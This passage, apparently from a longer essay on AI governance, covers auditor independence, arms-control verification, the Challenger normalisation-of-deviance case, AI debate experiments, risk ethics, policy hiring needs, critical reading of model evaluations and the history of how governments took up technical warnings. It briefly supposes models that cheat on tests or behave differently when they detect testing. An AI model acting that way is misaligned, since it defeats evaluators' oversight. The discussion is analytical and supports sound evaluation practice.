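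The measurements carry over less well to AI. Gujarat had a legal limit of 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre, and a second engineer with the same equipment could check the first one's reading. There is no comparable unit for how much a model helps someone build a weapon, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently when someone repeats the test.

There are also far fewer frontier developers than polluting plants. If a state had ten developers and rechecked two audits a year, each developer would be rechecked about once every five years. It would be better to repeat a fifth of the tests at every developer. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an AI auditor would. A state could therefore assign auditors at random for several years at a time, pay them from a levy on all developers, and have someone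 else repeat a sample of their work. None of this has been tried in AI, so the Gujarat results justify a trial but don't prove that the approach would succeed.

### International relations and security studies

Scholars of international relations and security ask how states can keep an agreement when each suspects the other of planning to break it. This matters for AI because no world regulator can punish a government for training a forbidden model the way Gujarat's regulator could punish a plant by cutting off its electricity. These scholars study past treaties and work out what each side would gain by cheating, how soon the other would notice, and how it could respond.

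*Verification* means checking that the parties to an agreement are keeping it. It need not catch every breach. Paul Nitze, who negotiated arms treaties for the United States, thought it was good enough if a country could detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond.

What states can verify affects what they agree to. In the talks that led to the 1963 nuclear test ban, the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year to check whether suspicious tremors came from underground tests, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. They settled on a treaty that left underground testing legal and banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the other's explosions from a distance.

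Later treaties allowed inspectors in. Under New START, which came into force in 2011, the United States and Russia told each other how many warheads each deployed missile carried. Each side could make up to ten visits a year to bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads. Suppose a country secretly put extra warheads on one missile in ten, and inspectors picked one missile at random on each visit. The chance of catching at least one violation in a year would be

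1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

and over two years it would be about 88%. The inspectors would have looked at only a small part of the arsenal, but a government planning to cheat would have to expect exposure fairly soon.

AI models are harder to count than missiles, because anyone with the weights can copy them onto a drive. Verification proposals therefore focus on computing hardware. A few companies make the most advanced chips, and large data centres need so much electricity and cooling that they are hard to hide.

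In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues describe six ways to verify compliance with rules for AI projects that use thousands of advanced chips. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A state might use these approaches to check that another state had evaluated a powerful model before releasing it widely.

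Having several methods means that a cheat would have to defeat them all. If each of the six missed a given violation half the time, and their failures were independent, all six would miss it only once in 64 times. Real failures would be less independent, because a government that controls a data centre can both threaten the staff and tamper with the equipment.

Baker and colleagues say that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of these technologies. The designs must also protect secrets, since no government will let a rival's inspectors leave with its model weights. Engineers will have to solve much of this, but they need negotiators to tell them what each side would accept and how much cheating it could tolerate.

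Even good verification can't make a state stay in an agreement. New START inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and had not resumed when Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Arms control scholars can explain how rivals kept past agreements, but they can't say whether the United States and China will want one on AI.

### Sociology, psychology and safety research

Sociologists have found that an organisation can fail to act on a danger its staff have discussed openly for years, and they study how ordinary working habits lead to this. Inspectors, by contrast, look for things that people are trying to hide. Psychologists use experiments to study errors of judgement in individuals.

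The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, reading NASA's records and interviewing the people involved. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) traces how engineers assessed the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets. The joints were designed on the assumption that hot gas would not damage the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They investigated, calculated that the seal still had a margin of safety, and recorded the damage as an acceptable risk.

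Later flights came back with worse damage. Each time, the engineers compared it with the damage they had already accepted instead of with the original design, and each safe landing seemed to confirm their judgement. Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*. She concluded that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, not broken them to keep to the schedule as she had expected, and that the rules had allowed the group to redefine what was normal.

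On the evening before the space shuttle Challenger's launch in January 1986, very cold weather was forecast. Engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying because they worried that cold would stiffen the rings that sealed the booster joints. NASA's managers challenged their evidence, and the company's own managers withdrew the advice. The presidential commission that investigated the accident later compared all 24 earlier flights. All four with joints at 63°F or below had ring damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. The engineers had discussed the damaged flights without comparing them with the undamaged ones, which made the effect of cold much harder to see.

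The same thing could happen at a frontier developer. Suppose a model cheats on a test, nobody is harmed, and the team lists the behaviour as a known issue. When the next model cheats more cleverly, the team may ask only whether it is much worse than the last one. A developer can guard against this by writing down, before testing, which results would stop a release, and by asking someone outside the team to compare the results with that original list.

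Vaughan chose a case that ended in disaster, so her study can't show how often organisations accept odd results that turn out to be harmless. But it proved useful again after the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003. The investigators brought Vaughan in to help and found that NASA had come to treat strikes by loose foam in much the same way.

AI researchers turned to social science for a different reason. In February 2019, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, both then at OpenAI, published *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They expected developers to teach AI systems human values largely by asking people to judge the systems' answers. But people have biases, get tired, and can't easily judge answers on subjects they don't understand, so a system that learns from their judgements may learn their mistakes.

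One possible solution was *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges which is right. The hope is that lies are easier to expose than to defend, so the judge can reach the truth on questions too hard for them to answer alone. Language models in 2019 could not argue well enough to test this, so Irving and Askell proposed replacing them with people who knew much more about the subject than the judge did. Machine learning researchers had little training in choosing participants, writing neutral instructions or measuring bias, while experimental psychologists did these things routinely.

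The first results were discouraging. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano reported from experiments at OpenAI that a dishonest debater could build an argument so long and tangled that the honest debater couldn't find the flaw, despite knowing the argument was wrong.

Later experiments went better. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues had people argue about short stories that the judge could not read in full. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after hearing from a single adviser who might be lying. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Akbir Khan and colleagues, 2024) found that human judges reached 88% accuracy after language models debated, compared with 60% without a debate.

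So the models soon took over the role Irving and Askell had wanted people to play, but people still have to judge, and the psychology of judging remains relevant. These experiments used questions about stories, and the questions had known answers. The results give less reason for confidence when no person can check a disputed scientific claim, or when a judge is under pressure to approve a product. Irving later became chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, and Askell, a philosopher by training, went on to shape the character of Anthropic's models.

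### Philosophy and political theory

If a company's scientists estimate a one in 1,000 chance that its next model will cause a global catastrophe, and everyone accepts the estimate, somebody still has to decide whether the company may go ahead. Philosophers ask what could justify imposing such a risk on other people. They propose a principle, apply it to real and imagined cases, and revise it if it leads to conclusions they can't accept.

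A one-in-1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people alive has the same expected death toll as the certain death of 8 million. Better evidence about the model would not settle which is worse. Some philosophers would treat the two as equally bad, while others think extinction is much worse because it also prevents all future lives. Someone who cares most about fairness might object more to the certain deaths, since 8 million people would die for everyone else's benefit.

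Another principle, that nobody may endanger people without their consent, would let any one person veto aviation if taken literally. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), Sven Ove Hansson proposed that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Road traffic can meet this test, because drivers endanger one another and nearly everyone benefits from travel.

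Frontier AI is a harder case because a farmer in a country with no AI industry would share the danger of an engineered pandemic but not the profits. Supporters of rapid development can reply that new medicines would reach the farmer too. That may be true, but it depends on prices, patents and public health services. Machine learning experts know no more about these than other people do.

People who can't follow the evidence may ban something safe or allow something reckless, so there is a case for leaving decisions about AI to specialists. But a surgeon who knows the odds of an operation still needs permission from the patient, who has to live with the result. AI specialists also disagree about the risks, so a government that leaves the decision to them must first make a political choice about which ones to trust.

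Disagreements about AI policy involve values as well as facts. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three influential texts on AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which fears human extinction, puts survival first. The investor Marc Andreessen wants growth and sees regulation as an obstacle to it. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies present harms, wants technology that serves marginalised communities and would refuse some systems even if they worked. Three manifestos can't represent everyone who holds these views, but they show why the same test result could lead informed readers to opposite policies.

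If specialists alone can't settle how to govern AI, governments need a way to hear from everyone else. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) examined public consultations on AI in Australia, Colombia and the United States. They grouped respondents by self-description, looked at how each government publicised its questions, and checked whether it showed that it had used any of the answers.

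Few people made submissions. Australia received 510, or about one for every 50,000 people, the United States received 326, or about one per million, and Colombia received 73, or about one per 700,000. In Colombia, more than half came from academia. In the United States, 74% came from individuals, but most people answered only a few of the government's nine main questions and 52 sub-questions.

Colombia gave people just over a week to comment on its draft plan and published the final version six days after the deadline, with the draft's structure and content intact. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that its technical staff had analysed the comments and used the relevant ones, but the plan did not show where. The US government sought comments on the publication of model weights, but its report did not show how they had influenced its conclusions.

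Australia did more. Its two-month consultation included a virtual town hall with 345 participants. Five months later, the government published a response that linked public concerns to specific measures, including a temporary group of expert advisers. Aaronson and Moreno nevertheless conclude that none of the three governments really changed its policy in response to the comments. This seems harsh on Australia, given their own evidence.

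A consultation can be useful even when few people respond. Exporters' comments helped the US government repair an unworkable clause in the chip controls, and the number of people who had noticed the fault didn't matter. But a few hundred volunteers can't consent on behalf of a country, especially when many of them follow AI policy closely or work in the field.

Elected legislatures have a better claim to decide what risks companies may take, since voters can remove their members. But they answer only to their own citizens, and a catastrophe could kill people anywhere. Political theorists have described this problem clearly but have not agreed on a procedure that would give a farmer in another country a say in what a company in California may risk.

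## How much technical knowledge policy work needs

A government office with one vacancy for AI policy has to decide which kind of knowledge it lacks most. Whether it should hire a technologist, as many people in the field would advise, depends on who else is available and what the new person will do each day.

### The case that technologists are scarce

In a 2026 review of careers in technical governance, 80,000 Hours calls people with quantitative backgrounds "badly undersupplied" in policy work and says there are far more open roles than qualified people. It says most policy organisations are short of people who can follow machine learning research, trace how chips get from factory to user, or judge the results of a model evaluation. The review is based on conversations with experts and does not count vacancies or applicants. 80,000 Hours made a similar claim in March 2024, in *The case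 for taking your technical expertise to the field of AI policy*, after talking to experts in Washington who said that even a bachelor's degree in computer science could be highly sought after.

*Techies Wanted*, an essay urging engineers and scientists to consider policy, offers anecdotes about things that influential policymakers had failed to understand, such as how easily someone can remove a model's safeguards by *fine-tuning* it, which means training a finished model a little further on new examples. One policymaker reportedly did not know that fine-tuning takes only a small fraction of the compute of the original training, and came to favour restrictions on publishing some models after learning this. If this second-hand story is true, the policymaker needed one fact. A well-briefed aide with a history degree could have supplied it, but somebody had to realise that it mattered.

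The most quoted statistic comes from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). *Tech Ethics & Policy*, an article about the institute's fellowship programme, says that fewer than 1% of new AI doctoral graduates go into public service. The source is probably Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, which put the share entering government at 0.76% in 2022. That figure covers the United States and Canada and comes from the Taulbee Survey, a yearly survey of university computing departments, to which 182 of the 297 departments approached replied. The published counts imply that three new AI PhDs took government jobs that year, while 79 went into academia and 280 into industry.

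The claim is now out of date. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 1.96% for 2024, or about nine people. The share is still very small, and with so few people, a handful of individual decisions could explain the whole increase.

Even the newer figure is weak evidence of a shortage. It counts only first jobs, so it leaves out researchers who join an agency after ten years in industry, and it does not measure how many posts governments had available. Some graduates would also have been ineligible for some of those posts, because some US government roles require citizenship and about two-thirds of new computer science PhDs in the two countries in 2022 were international students.

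80,000 Hours warns that frontier developers pay technical staff much more than governments and think tanks do, and that the gap grows with seniority. If an agency can't fill a post because it pays too little, the post might stay empty even if universities produced many more machine learning graduates.

According to the same review, many roles need less technical expertise than people assume. Most decision makers are generalists, so an adviser who can explain to a senator's aide what a compute threshold means in practice is often more useful than one who works at the frontier of research. An agency can still have a shortage if too few of its people can do even that. But the PhD statistic is weaker evidence of a shortage, because it counts people who know far more machine learning than most of these jobs require.

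### What employers ask for

In 2023 Sam Clarke interviewed a small number of people who were hiring in AI governance. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a 2026 review of what is known about the field's hiring needs, summarises his findings. Research organisations, think tanks and AI companies wanted researchers who could develop a valuable agenda of their own, including policy proposals. Some company teams also wanted people to help put policies into practice. According to the review, much may have changed since 2023.

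More recent surveys put more weight on political experience. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025), a survey conducted for the 80,000 Hours newsletter, reports that people who run AI safety organisations had trouble finding good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew the AI field. For policy jobs, one to three years of general policy experience was enough. Engineers were not among the hardest people to find, which seems to conflict with 80,000 Hours' own claim about engineers. But AI safety organisations attract engineers more easily than government departments do, so both claims could be right about different employers.

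MATS Research, which runs a training programme for AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. Only a minority of the interviews concerned governance. In governance, the main gap was policy knowledge combined with direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist, what regulators can do, or how Congress differs from the executive branch.

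The hiring managers who spoke to BlueDot for *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* said their ideal policy lead has worked directly with government, knows whom to approach, and has a record of turning complex technical research into clear memos. BlueDot trains people for the field and used the article to advertise its own course, but this description matches what MATS Research heard.

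Job advertisements give a broader view than interviews. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (Zurek, 2026) analyses three years of AI safety and security posts on 80,000 Hours' job board, which labels each post with the main skills the job requires. Of these posts, 386 were in public institutions, more than half of them at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The figures in the last column are the total minus the institute's posts.

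| Main skills needed | All public institutions (386 posts) | UK AISI (215 posts) | Other public institutions (171 posts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 55% | 39% | 75% |
| Research | 48% | 54% | 40% |
| Software engineering | 24% | 33% | 12% |

An institute that tests models needs many engineers, while other public bodies mostly advertise for policy skills. Among 349 leadership posts at organisations of all kinds, 34% were labelled as needing policy skills and 3% as needing software engineering. A post labelled "policy" may still need someone who understands models, and "research" may mean legal or technical research. Zurek also notes that employers fill many jobs without advertising them on this board.

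Job advertisements show which skills employers want, but not how hard those skills are to find. If 100 suitable people apply for each policy post and two apply for each engineering post, engineers are scarcer even if there are four times as many policy posts.

*AI Ethics and Governance in the Job Market* (Wiese, Subbu Rathinam et al., 2025) used a much larger data set of nearly 4.5 million US postings for AI-related jobs from 2018 to 2023. It found that employers wanted less scientific and technical skill, and more project management, for AI governance jobs than for AI ethics jobs. But most of these governance jobs have little to do with catastrophic risk or with making laws. The occupation with the highest share of AI governance postings was financial specialist, and a bank may need one to check that its lending software obeys the law. The search terms for governance also included "compliance"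 and "risk management", so the method favoured jobs that ask for those skills.

Someone would have to compare technical posts with other policy posts to show that technologists are scarcer, looking at the number of qualified applicants, how long posts stay empty and the salaries offered. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found surprisingly little current public information about governance hiring. It mentions unpublished data that point to a need both for people who combine technical and policy knowledge and for experienced political operators. Others claim that the field's greatest shortage is of advocates.

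The published surveys are therefore stronger evidence of a shortage of people who know both AI and policy than of a shortage of technologists. An engineer can become one of these people by learning how a government works, and a policy graduate can do so by learning enough about AI for the job.

### What three jobs require

The tasks in a policy job suggest how much technical knowledge it needs. A legislative aide advises an elected member and helps write bills. An agency lawyer turns a statute into rules that the agency can defend in court. An evaluation policy lead, at a government institute or a frontier developer, decides what should happen in response to a test result, such as delaying a model's release.

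| Job | Must be able to explain | Must read critically | Must do unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislative aide | How training a model differs from using it, what a compute threshold counts, and why a company can't take back published weights | A lobbyist's or campaigner's summary of test results | Brief a member on one page, and find out why two specialists disagree |
| Agency lawyer | What the rule measures and how a company might get round it | Engineers' comments on a draft, and a developer's safety document | Draft a technical definition and calculate whether a given product meets it |
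| Evaluation policy lead | How testers try to bring out a model's abilities, and how uncertain the result is | A full evaluation report, with its methods and statistics | Set the pass mark before testing begins, and rerun a simple test |

An aide needs to notice when a statement can't be right. A California committee's analysis gave a compute threshold as a speed, but such a threshold counts total calculations. An aide who knew that would have caught the mistake, even without knowing how to train a model.

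Allison Jia, who had studied biomechanical engineering and computer science, spent ten weeks with a US Senate committee in 2024 as a Stanford HAI fellow. She worked on a bill about how the federal government buys and uses AI. Her team consulted more than 100 companies, campaign groups, agencies and others, and revised the bill in response. When Jia objected to a definition, she researched it and brought evidence, and her colleagues made changes. A good organiser from any discipline could have handled the consultation, but someone without her technical training might have missed the fault in the definition. This account, which Stanford HAI published to promote its fellowship, doesn't show how the bill would have turned out without her.

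The agency lawyer needs more arithmetic than the aide. Under the US chip controls, an exporter who misreads the formula can get a score twice the correct one, and a lawyer who can't repeat the calculation has to trust whichever engineer did it. The lawyer also needs to be able to ask engineers what a company would lose by keeping a chip just under each limit, and to understand the answer, but doesn't need to know how to design a chip.

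The evaluation policy lead has the most technical job of the three. For evaluation work, *Techies Wanted* recommends programming, experience with language models, and knowledge of the field under test, such as biosecurity. It also lists sound experimental design, which a person can learn in social science, and the ability to make a vague concept measurable, but says most jobs would not require all of these skills. A psychologist who can program could be a better choice than an engineer who has never designed an experiment.

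### Reading an evaluation report

Suppose an official with a law degree has to advise a minister on whether to rely on a report in which a developer concludes that its new model gives a novice "no meaningful help" in making a toxin. The report describes two tests. In the first, testers asked the model for instructions 50 times, and it never gave a complete and correct set. In the second, 80 volunteers with no laboratory training each wrote a plan for making a harmless substitute. Of the 40 who used the model, 12 produced a sound plan, compared with 9 of the 40 who had only a search engine, and the difference was not statistically significant.

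She can begin by comparing the conclusion with what the developer tested. The conclusion is about making a toxin, but both tests were about writing. No volunteer entered a laboratory, so the tests can't show whether someone with a good plan would succeed.

She should also ask which version of the model the testers used and whether its safeguards were on. If they were, the 50 failures may all have been refusals, which would be a good sign about the safeguards but wouldn't show what the model could do for somebody who got past them. This matters most if the developer intends to publish the weights, because anyone could then fine-tune the safeguards away. If the public version can search the web and the tested one could not, the report describes a weaker product than the one on sale.

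Then there is the effort that testers made to bring out the ability, which specialists call *elicitation*. They can reword a request, give the model tools, show it examples, fine-tune it, or simply keep trying. Imagine that the model gives correct instructions 2% of the time. The chance that it fails 50 times in a row is

0.98^50 ≈ 36%

so more than a third of such tests would find nothing. A determined user who tried 200 times would have about a 98% chance of getting at least one correct set, although a novice might not recognise it.

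If a test finds no successes, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives roughly the highest plausible success rate, at 95% confidence. For 50 attempts this is 6%. The testers would need about 300 failed attempts to bring it down to 1%. This rule assumes that each attempt is independent and resembles what a real user would do, so repeating one clumsy request 300 times would not help.

It also matters who did the testing. Developers test their own models, and government institutes and independent organisations such as METR and Apollo Research test them too. *Techies Wanted* warns that a company might use internal evaluations mainly to appear safe. The official can ask who chose the pass mark, whether they chose it before seeing the results, and whether the testers could publish without the company's approval. Outside testers may still know less about the model than the company's own staff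 if they had only two days with a version with its safeguards on.

The volunteer trial looks reassuring until she checks its size. The success rates were 30% and 22.5%, a difference of 7.5 percentage points. A standard approximation gives the range of differences compatible with the data:

0.075 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70/40 + 0.225 × 0.775/40) ≈ 0.075 ± 0.19

The true effect could therefore be anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 27. At the top of that range, the model would more than double a novice's chance of writing a sound plan. "Not statistically significant" means only that a trial with 80 people could not distinguish the measured effect from no effect.

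A positive result would have been easier to interpret. One correct set of instructions proves that the model can produce them, though not how often it does so or how much they would help a novice. A negative result covers only the methods the testers tried on the version they had, and the model may have behaved differently if it detected that it was being tested.

The official should tell the minister that the report does not support its conclusion. She can recommend that the developer run a larger trial and repeat the first test with the safeguards off, more attempts and a pass mark fixed in advance. She doesn't need to know how to program to ask for this. But when the results come back, she will need an engineer to judge whether the fine-tuning was competent, and a biologist to judge whether writing a plan is anywhere near the hardest part of making a toxin.

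### Training for officials and legislators

Some technical fellows also teach, including members of the Stanford HAI group of 12, who taught AI literacy to policymakers during their summer in Washington. One of them, Jon Ball, gave presentations on it while working at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Stanford's article describes what the fellows did and how they felt about it, but includes no measure of what their audiences learned. The policymaker who changed position after hearing about fine-tuning learned something important, but one second-hand story is a weak basis for designing a course.

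The employers who spoke to MATS Research favoured practice over reading for engineers moving into policy. They thought people learn political timing, build relationships across parties and pick up the habits of a bureaucracy mainly by working inside institutions, so they recommended placing trainees in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. Practice may likewise help officials learn technical terms, which a student group at George Washington University found hard to teach to people from other fields. An official may remember the terms better after using them on a real document.

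A legislature could test without much difficulty whether a short course helps its staff spot faults in an AI evaluation. It could give them an evaluation report with ten deliberate faults, such as a missing comparison group or a test run with the safeguards left on, and count how many each person finds. It could then offer the course to half the offices, chosen at random, and give everyone a second report six months later. The other half could take the course afterwards. A satisfaction survey would be cheaper, but people can enjoy a lecture and learn little from it. The second report should also include a few questions that only a specialist could answer, to check that the course has not made staff too confident to consult one.

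## How governments took up earlier technical warnings

An official who understands a technical warning still has to get a government to act on it. Uptake, the process by which a warning comes to shape what a government discusses, funds or requires, can take two years or several decades. Among political scientists, Peter Haas tried to explain which experts governments listen to, and John Kingdon tried to explain when governments are ready to act. Earlier warnings about nuclear weapons, genetic engineering, the ozone layer and the climate give some idea of how well their theories work.

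### Experts who agree and hold office

Most ministers have no specialist training in what they decide. In his introduction to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, Haas (1992) cites a count that classed only 9.5% of the ministers who served between 1945 and 1981 as specialists, mostly engineers and agronomists. Governments have hired advisers to help them. The US federal government employed about 124,000 scientific and technical staff in 1954 and 238,000 in 1983.

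Haas argued that epistemic communities have particular influence. These are groups of recognised experts who share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy aim. Their members can come from any discipline. Economists as a whole don't qualify because they have no common political commitments, but a school of economists such as the Keynesians can.

An epistemic community may look like a lobby, since both want something from the government. Haas distinguishes them by how they respond when the evidence turns against them. Experts should withdraw from the debate if their beliefs about causes prove wrong, while a lobby would carry on. In disputes over whaling, for example, he separates the biologists who studied whales from both the industry's managers and the environmental campaigners. In practice, experts may be slower to give up a theory on which they have built a career.

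In Haas's account, leaders may not know what is happening after a crisis or a surprising discovery, or even which policy would serve their own interests. Experts then explain the causes, rule out some options and point out who would gain or lose from the others. If they also win posts in ministries, regulatory agencies and international bodies, they can keep shaping policy after the crisis. Leaders may consult experts for cynical reasons, such as to justify a decision they have already made or to share the blame if it goes wrong, but Haas thinks these experts can still move policy in a direction the leaders didn't intend.

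If Haas is right, a government that gives such a community of experts access should act earlier than one that doesn't, and its rules should resemble what the experts proposed. It would count against his theory if governments without these experts adopted the same rules at the same time, or if the experts agreed and held posts but policy did not change. He recommends comparing countries where a community was active with countries where it was not, and comparing policy before and after it arrived.

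Haas accepts that the distribution of power between states limits experts' influence, and that governments have reacted differently to the same evidence. Expert agreement can even end cooperation. In talks on managing international trade in commodities, new knowledge showed that a joint scheme would not benefit all sides, and the effort collapsed.

### Waiting for the right moment

Kingdon wanted to know why politicians suddenly take up an idea that has been around for years. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he drew on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington in the late 1970s. He concluded that problems, proposals and politics mostly develop separately.

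Officials notice a problem when a statistic changes or when a sudden, visible event, called a focusing event, draws attention to it. In December 1967, for example, a bridge between Ohio and West Virginia collapsed and killed 46 people, and within a year Congress had ordered national standards for bridge inspections. Meanwhile, specialists develop and debate proposals whether or not anyone in power is interested. Most of these proposals are dropped, and those that remain tend to be workable, affordable and acceptable to politicians. Politics changes independently, through events such as an election or a shift in the public mood.

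A policy window is a short period in which a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide. Somebody still has to connect them, and Kingdon called the people who do this *policy entrepreneurs*. An engineer who already had a draft inspection scheme in December 1967 was in a much better position than one who began writing that month, because attention might have shifted before the second finished.

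Kingdon's theory predicts long quiet periods followed by bursts of activity, and winning proposals that are older than the events that made them popular. A rule that grew steadily stricter as evidence accumulated, with no change in politics, would count against the theory. So would a case where all three elements were present and somebody worked hard to connect them, but the government still did nothing. The theory is hard to test in practice because people usually identify a policy window only after a law has passed.

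The two theories can both be true, since Haas mainly explains what a rule contains and Kingdon mainly explains when it arrives.

### Nuclear arms control

In the summer of 1960, a group met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to work out how the United States and the Soviet Union could limit nuclear weapons without trusting each other. Arms Control Wonk's *Endless Summer* (2012) names participants including the physicists Hans Bethe, Victor Weisskopf and Bernard Feld, the economists Thomas Schelling and Henry Rowen, the political scientist Morton Halperin, and the lawyer Louis Sohn. That autumn, the journal Daedalus published a special issue, *Arms Control* (1960), with an even wider range of contributors. Senator Hubert Humphrey wrote about how the government should organise its arms control work, and the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm argued for unilateral disarmament.

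The strategists' most important claim was that defending a country against missiles could make war more likely. Suppose each superpower has 1,000 missiles and a surprise attack would destroy 900 of the other side's. The victim could still fire 100, enough to ruin the attacker's cities, so neither side has a good reason to attack. Now suppose one side builds a defence that can shoot down 90 missiles. This would be of little use against 1,000, but it would cut the retaliation after a surprise attack from 100 missiles to 10. In a crisis, that side would have more reason to strike first, and the other side would have more reason to fear an attack and build extra missiles. Physicists and engineers could estimate how many missiles would survive an attack, while economists such as Schelling analysed how each side would reason about the other.

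In *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), from Haas's special issue, Emanuel Adler argues that this American community played a key role in creating the shared international idea of arms control. Because there had been no nuclear war to learn from, leaders' expectations depended on the experts' theories and models. Some of the group also took government posts. Jerome Wiesner, an engineer who had taken part in the summer study, became President Kennedy's science adviser in 1961, and Rowen went to the Pentagon.

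Soviet leaders took longer to persuade. When the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told the Soviet premier in 1967 that missile defences would speed up the arms race, the premier reacted angrily, since he saw nothing wrong with defending his own people. In 1972, 12 years after the summer study, the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which banned nationwide missile defences.

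This fits Haas's theory well, but Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the superpowers used arms control mainly to protect their own dominance and to contain disputes that might lead to war. Both feared that West Germany would acquire nuclear weapons, and McNamara thought that as many as seven other countries might soon do so. The 1963 ban on atmospheric tests made it much harder for a new country to develop a bomb. It also came with an unwritten understanding that the Soviet Union would leave West Berlin alone if West Germany stayed non-nuclear. McNamara told the Senate that the treaty could increase America's nuclear lead, because the United States was better at the underground tests it still allowed.

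Schelling's own disappointment with arms control supports Cameron. In 1985 he complained that it had gone wrong since the early 1970s. Negotiators had argued about numbers of weapons while both sides developed more accurate missiles and put several warheads on each, which made a first strike more tempting. This would be hard to explain if stability had been the superpowers' main aim.

But power politics alone doesn't explain why the 1972 treaty restricted defences. Leaders who only wanted to keep other countries weak had no obvious reason to leave their own cities exposed, whereas strategists had been recommending exactly that. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) helps reconcile the two accounts. It argues that successful agreements have served several purposes at once, and that supporters of the ABM Treaty used it to pursue disarmament, stability and other goals. The experts supplied the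 design, which their allies supported for other reasons.

Kingdon's theory explains the timing better. Diplomats had discussed a test ban for years before the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. According to Cameron, the crisis persuaded the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that confrontation could achieve nothing more, and Kennedy could face the German question only after that. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the ban in August 1963.

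The experts' achievements did not last indefinitely. President George W. Bush abrogated the ABM Treaty so that the United States could build a limited missile defence, according to *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, by the defence think tank CSBA. American and Russian scientists also supported joint nuclear programmes in the 1990s, but *Hard Problems, Soft Answers*, a study of those programmes, reports that many eventually faltered. People have usually blamed high politics and changing national interests.

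### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in hamsters. Other biologists asked what would happen if the altered bacteria escaped and spread, and Berg postponed that part of the work.

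By 1974 many laboratories could do similar experiments. That July, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on those that seemed most dangerous, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. In February 1975 about 150 people, mainly biologists but also some lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how the work could resume.

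The participants at Asilomar could not say how likely an accident was, so they agreed to match the precautions to the possible danger. Riskier experiments would need better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the country's biological research, turned this into detailed guidelines in June 1976, just under two years after the letter. The guidelines set out four levels of laboratory containment and prohibited some experiments.

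The biologists clearly shaped the rule, but they had an easier task than the nuclear strategists. The NIH already employed and consulted people like them, so they did not have to win over sceptical officials. The agency could enforce the guidelines by withdrawing grants, without a new law from Congress. The restrictions also mostly burdened the researchers who had asked for them.

The scientists also had a reason to act quickly, because writing their own rules might help them avoid stricter ones from Congress. Members introduced several bills in 1977, but none became law. The Asilomar organisers had kept biological weapons off the agenda, which made agreement easier but left misuse unaddressed. The guidelines did not bind companies that received no NIH money.

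The scientists' letter and the publicity around it, not an accident, opened the policy window. This is consistent with Haas's remark that experts can produce a shock themselves when their findings reach the news. Kingdon did not require a disaster, and the case counts against any version of his theory that does.

The NIH began to relax the guidelines once experiments suggested that the danger was smaller than people had feared. The first major revision took effect in 1979. Some early precautions had probably been unnecessary, and because the rules were guidelines and not a statute, officials could correct them without a vote in Congress.

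### The ozone layer

In June 1974, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, published a hypothesis about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Companies used these chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators because they were cheap, stable and not poisonous. Molina and Rowland argued that CFCs were so stable that they would drift up to the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would then destroy ozone, the gas that shields people from much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation:

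Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the first reaction, a chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone. In the second, it loses that oxygen atom and can react with more ozone, so a single chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. The harm to people would come years after the emissions, mainly as extra cases of skin cancer.

The US National Academy of Sciences largely supported the hypothesis in 1976, and the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. Canada, Sweden and Norway also acted early. The European Community, with large chemical producers in Britain and France, did much less. An international agreement in March 1985 committed governments to cooperate on research but did not require them to cut CFCs.

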